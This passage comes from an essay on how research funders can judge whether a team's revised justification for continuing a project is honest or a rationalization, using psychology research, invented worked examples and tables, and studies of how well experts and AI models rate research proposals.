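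### Whether the work did good, and whether the reasoning was sound and sincere

No one yet knows whether the work did good. RLHF made models more useful and better behaved, and gave researchers a working system to study. It also helped create a product that intensified competition. Even Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

The reasoning at the time looks better than the outcome. It made sense to build the simple method before the complicated ones, and many others agreed with Christiano about this. He was badly wrong about how soon the later methods would work, and if Habryka remembers correctly, he also underestimated the commercial effect. Neither error shows that the original bet was unreasonable. The overhang argument was the weakest part of his defence because it depended on estimates that nobody could make reliably.

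Ngo's claims about sincerity are harder to support. He argues that money, prestige and reluctance to criticise powerful people led many alignment researchers to rationalize, and says he has to treat Christiano as "basically just defending his past self". His evidence is that Christiano never publicly criticised OpenAI while working there, and that the original version of the 2023 post didn't mention ChatGPT or InstructGPT. Leaving out ChatGPT is a real gap in a post about whether RLHF had sped up AI. Leaving out InstructGPT matters less than Ngo thinks, because the InstructGPT comparison didn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

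Christiano, however, left OpenAI in early 2021, well before ChatGPT, to return to theoretical research. A commenter noted that this is surprising if he was motivated by prestige. Ngo replied that after a few years at a leading company, staying longer brings much less prestige. If so, Ngo's explanation fits both staying and leaving, and Christiano's career is little evidence of his motives. His early writing is better evidence, and the main reasons he gave there are much the same as those he gave in 2023.

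## Combine the tests into a verdict

Real revisions usually pass some of the four tests and fail others. Google DeepMind's interpretability team passed the timing test but didn't say what would count as failure for its approach as a whole. The lie-detector team has a clear failure condition but no new evidence for its new route. To reach a verdict, a reviewer needs to know how much each result should count and whether it reflects the merit of the new route or the honesty of the change.

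### What each answer is worth

| Failed test | What it most plausibly means | Commonest innocent explanation | How a rationalizing team can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record of the new route before the bad result | The team found the route while looking for a reason to continue | Nobody wrote it down, or nobody could have known about it yet | It listed every route it could think of at the start |
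| No evidence that favours the new route | The team decided to continue before it had its reasons | The team knows something that it hasn't managed to put into words | It happens upon good evidence during a biased search |
| The new route would not have justified starting | A side benefit has become the main one | Most of the cost is in the past, so finishing is worthwhile | It picks a route so valuable, if real, that it would justify anything |
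| No failure condition | The team would continue whatever happened | The benefit is too distant to measure | It chooses a condition that it is sure to meet |

The best evidence of honesty is a specific account of what the team learned, when they learned it, and why it favours the new route. An early record of the new route is weaker evidence, because a team that listed many routes at the start will always have a record of the one it later chooses. The start test is better evidence of the project's merit than of the team's honesty, since honest and rationalizing teams can both be halfway through a project that nobody would start today.

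A missing failure condition is weak evidence of rationalization if nobody asked the team for one, but much stronger evidence if the team refused the reviewer's offer to help write one. The reviewer should make that offer, because this is the only test a team can still pass after the review has begun.

She should put her questions to the people who made the change. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine that Dana, having persuaded herself that she could keep the newspaper seller's $20, later sees Julio keep extra change in a café. She reasons that if it was all right for her, it is all right for him. The only bias in her reasoning comes from the belief she started with. Similarly, someone who joins the lie-detector team in month 14 may accept that training is the point of the project, reason honestly from there, and pass every test of sincerity, even if the original change was a rationalization.

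### Failures with a common cause

Counting the failed tests can mislead, because a team that keeps poor records will tend to fail several at once. It can't show that it considered the route early, what it learned, or when it learned it.

An invented example shows how much this matters. There are 100 honest teams and 100 rationalizing ones. Thirty of the honest teams and 50 of the rationalizing ones have no usable records, so they fail both the timing check and the evidence check. Among teams with records, an honest team has a 10% chance of failing each check and a rationalizing team has a 50% chance, with the two results independent.

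| | Honest teams | Rationalizing teams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the check on timing | 37 | 75 | 2.0 |
| Fail both checks | 30.7 | 62.5 | 2.0 |
| Fail both checks despite having records | 0.7 | 12.5 | 18 |

Failing one check doubles the odds that a team is rationalizing. Failing both raises the odds no further, though it would quadruple them if the checks were independent. This is because nearly all the honest teams that fail both do so for lack of records. If a team has good records, failing both is far stronger evidence against it.

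The reviewer should ask why the team failed each test and count each cause once. If the cause is missing documents, she can look for the same information elsewhere, such as the funder's correspondence or team members' emails.

### How often the verdict will be wrong

Even a careful reviewer will accuse some honest teams of rationalizing. In another invented example, she examines 100 revisions, of which 40 are rationalized. She flags 70% of the rationalized ones and 20% of the honest ones. The second column shows the results if only 10 of the 100 are rationalized and she is just as accurate.

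| | 40 of 100 rationalized | 10 of 100 rationalized |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalized revisions she flags | 28 | 7 |
| Honest revisions she flags | 12 | 18 |
| Share of her flags that are right | 70% | 28% |
| Rationalized revisions she misses | 12 | 3 |

In the first case, 28 of her 40 flags are right and the other 12 fall on honest teams. In the second, most of the teams she flags are honest. Her judgment is equally good in both cases, but the second has 90 honest teams she could wrongly flag.

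Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suspect that rationalization is common, but say there is no straightforward way to measure how common. The psychologists Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer think it is rare. In a reply to Cushman's *Rationalization is rational* (2020), they cite an experiment that tricked people into believing they had chosen one holiday destination over another. People then liked the "chosen" place more, but by less than a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. Dahl and Waltzer expect rationalization mainly where people struggle to decide between comparable options. Whether to finish a disappointing project is often that kind of decision, so rationalization may be more common among revisions than in everyday life, though this is a guess.

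With error rates like these, a flag should lead to more questions rather than punishment. Suppose a second reviewer, equally accurate and with independent errors, examined the 25 flagged teams in the second column. She would flag about 5 of the 7 rationalizing teams and 4 of the 18 honest ones, so a little over half of the teams flagged twice would be rationalizing. But if she reads the same thin file, she will probably repeat the first reviewer's mistakes, so she would do better to interview someone who has left the team.

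### Who should judge

The evidence that Schwitzgebel and Ellis collect suggests that choosing clever and experienced reviewers is unlikely to solve the problem. Stanovich, West and Toplak reviewed several studies and found that the tendency to favour one's own side is largely independent of intelligence. Dan Kahan found that, on several measures, people who reason more deliberately show more motivated thinking. Clever people are better at spotting weak arguments, but also at finding arguments for what they already want to believe, and experts have more facts to choose from.

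Training in argument doesn't seem to help much either. When Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and to other people, the order of the dilemmas swayed the philosophers' judgements as much as anyone else's. The philosophers were also at least as likely to then endorse a general principle that made their swayed judgements look consistent. Another study, by Schwitzgebel and Rust, found that ethicists' behaviour matched their stated moral views about as loosely as other professors' did. This suggests that ethicists rationalize no less than their colleagues, but not that they rationalize more. None of these studies involved people judging research projects, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis call the evidence limited.

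Vigilance can even backfire. Someone who searches her own reasoning for bias and finds none may come away more confident that she was objective.

This applies to reviewers as well as teams, since an accusation of rationalizing can itself be a rationalization. Schwitzgebel and Ellis add that such suspicions tend to escalate. Suppose Sara notices that Camila is rationalizing, but Camila can't see it and thinks Sara is. Each then trusts the other less and notices the other's growing distrust.

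There should be at least two judges, all from outside the team. The official who approved the original grant is a poor choice because she would like her decision to have been right. It helps if one judge would like the method to succeed and another would like it to fail. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest that researchers state openly which conclusions they would rather not reach, and judges could do this before they open the file.

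One judge should also assess the new route before learning its history, since a reviewer who already suspects the team will find the route less convincing. Someone else can then adjust that assessment for the number of routes the team may have considered.

### How far experts agree about merit

Experts often disagree about merit, even though it sounds easier to judge than honesty. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

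Before the discussion, when a researcher preferred one proposal to another, a researcher from the other pair agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't improve agreement overall (49% afterwards). It helped only when the researcher reported strong confidence, where agreement reached 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, and estimated agreement at 77% on the resulting 92 pairs.

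We can estimate the researchers' accuracy from how often they agree. Suppose that one proposal in each pair is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 53% means that each is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% means 80%. If the researchers share prejudices, they may agree this often but be right less often.

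These figures probably understate what a funder's reviewers could achieve. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Some were judging work outside their specialities. Using transcripts of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about relevant earlier work. More time would resolve many of those disagreements, but would help less with the 23% that came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently.

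A funder can use the same procedure. Her reviewers score the new route separately, discuss it, then score it again and say how confident they are. If none of them is strongly confident, she should treat the route's merit as unknown, however eloquent the reviews are, and perhaps pay for a short trial.

AI models have no salary at stake, but the evidence so far suggests that they are poor judges of research proposals. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance. The comparison slightly favours people, because they could discuss the proposals and the models could not. *SoundnessBench* (2026) reports that models are persistently too optimistic about whether machine learning proposals are methodologically sound, which would be a serious fault in a reviewer of a struggling project.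 AI companies also seem cautious about relying on models for such judgments. *rTaste* (2026) cites a METR assessment that found no evidence that any of four leading companies relied on AI agents to set research agendas or budgets. Models are better suited to the clerical part of a review, such as finding the earliest mention of a route in a thousand pages of minutes.

### What a researcher's persistence may reveal

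Cushman, who worked with Schwitzgebel to test the philosophers, argues that rationalization can be useful. People often act from instinct, habit or social convention, without working out what to do. Evolution, experience and culture have shaped these tendencies, so they contain information that people may never have put into words. When people later invent beliefs that would have made their actions reasonable, they make some of that information available for reasoning. Cushman calls the result a "useful fiction" because the beliefs didn't cause the action but may well be true.

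In one of Cushman's examples, someone recoils from a snake instinctively, without knowing that many are venomous. She explains her reaction by concluding that snakes are dangerous, and can then warn other people. In another, pregnant women in Fiji avoid certain seafood because custom forbids it. Cushman suggests that a woman who asks herself why she avoids it might conclude that it is harmful, and so keep it from her baby too. Dahl and Waltzer object that in interviews most of the women already believed the food was risky, so their reasons may not have been invented afterwards.

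Something similar could happen in research. Suppose the member of the lie-detector team who has trained the most probes wants to continue. She says it's because the project trains people, but her real reason is that the pattern of errors looks to her like a fault in the data, though she couldn't say why. Her stated reason is a rationalization, but her persistence may still be good evidence that the probe deserves another try.

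Schwitzgebel and Ellis replied that Cushman had described only an atypical kind of rationalization. Dana, for example, finds no hidden wisdom in her wish to keep $20. They thought stressing the benefits would obscure how often people use rationalization to justify selfish or harmful acts. Cushman largely accepted the distinction. He now separates "self-serving" rationalization, which usually makes reasoning worse, from "self-benefitting" rationalization, which improves it, and says it is unknown whether the same mental process produces both.

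Weinberg and Weinberg (2020) argue in *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* that habits contain good information only where people get frequent, clear feedback, and this is the objection that matters most to funders. A daily commuter will develop sound instincts about the route, but someone saving for retirement makes few decisions and learns the results decades later, so there is little reason to trust her instincts. Even plentiful feedback may not help a person who notices only what confirms her view. Their example is their father, who they say has spent 40 years failing to beat the stock market.

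Some research decisions get quick, frequent feedback, and others get little. A person who trains probes sees the results within hours and has done it hundreds of times, so her hunch that the data are faulty deserves some weight. She may choose a research programme only three or four times in her life and may never find out whether it made AI safer, so her hunch that the programme will do good deserves much less weight.

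A reviewer can test the first kind of hunch with little effort by asking the researcher to predict, before anyone sees the results, which of the next ten small experiments will succeed. If the researcher's predictions are much better than her colleagues', she knows something they don't, even if she can't explain it.

A field may also benefit from people who defend an unpopular approach whatever the evidence, because they give it the best possible hearing. Schwitzgebel and Ellis mention this argument but doubt that the benefit outweighs the drawbacks, partly because biases may not be evenly distributed. If everyone's salary depends on the same kind of work, the stubborn people will mostly defend that work.

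### What to do in each case

The funder should decide whether to pay for the future work on its merits, and decide separately how far to trust what the team tells her.

| | Honestly adopted | Rationalized |
|---|---|---|
| **Good route** | Fund it and trust the team's forecasts as before | Fund it, but give the team's forecasts less weight and have an outsider measure progress |
| **Poor route** | Decline, and invite the team to propose something else | Decline, and ask for outside evidence with the next application |

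Refusing to fund a good route because the team rationalized would hurt the people the route would help. The job-training director was only lucky about the health referrals, but the funder should still pay for them, perhaps with someone else in charge. She should also ask for his current reasons, which may be better than his first ones.

A funder should treat an honest team with a poor route differently, because if the team loses its reputation along with its grant, other teams will learn to hide their failures. The funder may still adjust for honest errors in the team's forecasts. Christiano admitted that his early schedules were too optimistic, which is a reason to allow extra time for his next one but not to doubt his candour.

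The two decisions are linked because a funder often has only the team's own estimate of the work's value. Suppose the reviewer has flagged a team that promises 5 units of value for 4 person-years. If the team rationalized, the funder should count its unsupported claims at half their stated value, and otherwise in full. If 70% of flags are right, the funder should count those claims at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1, or 65% of their stated value.

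- If outside evidence supports 4 of the 5 units, the total is 4 + 0.65, or about 4.7 units. The work is still worth funding.
- If outside evidence supports only 1 unit, the total is 1 + 4 × 0.65, or 3.6 units. The work no longer covers its cost.

If only 28% of flags were right, the second total would be 4.4 units and the funder should pay. Doubts about honesty can therefore justify changing a funding decision, but only through the claims that nobody else can check. The team can remove most of this effect by finding outside evidence. Over time, a record of the team's forecasts and their outcomes will be a better guide to its reliability than any reviewer's verdict on its motives.

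The funder's wording also matters. If she writes "The record doesn't show what led you to this route," she is making a claim that she can establish and the team can answer with a document. "You are rationalizing" would be a guess about what the team was thinking, and given the numbers above, it could easily be wrong.

The lie-detector team learned nothing new in favour of training, and by its own figures a purpose-built training programme would do more good than finishing the probe. The team probably rationalized, but the funder can act without settling that. She should decline to fund a second year on the probe and offer to consider funding a purpose-built programme, run either by this team or by a group with more teaching experience. If the team gladly accepts, she has some reason to think she misjudged it. If it instead gives a third reason why the probe matters, she should trust its next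 forecast less.
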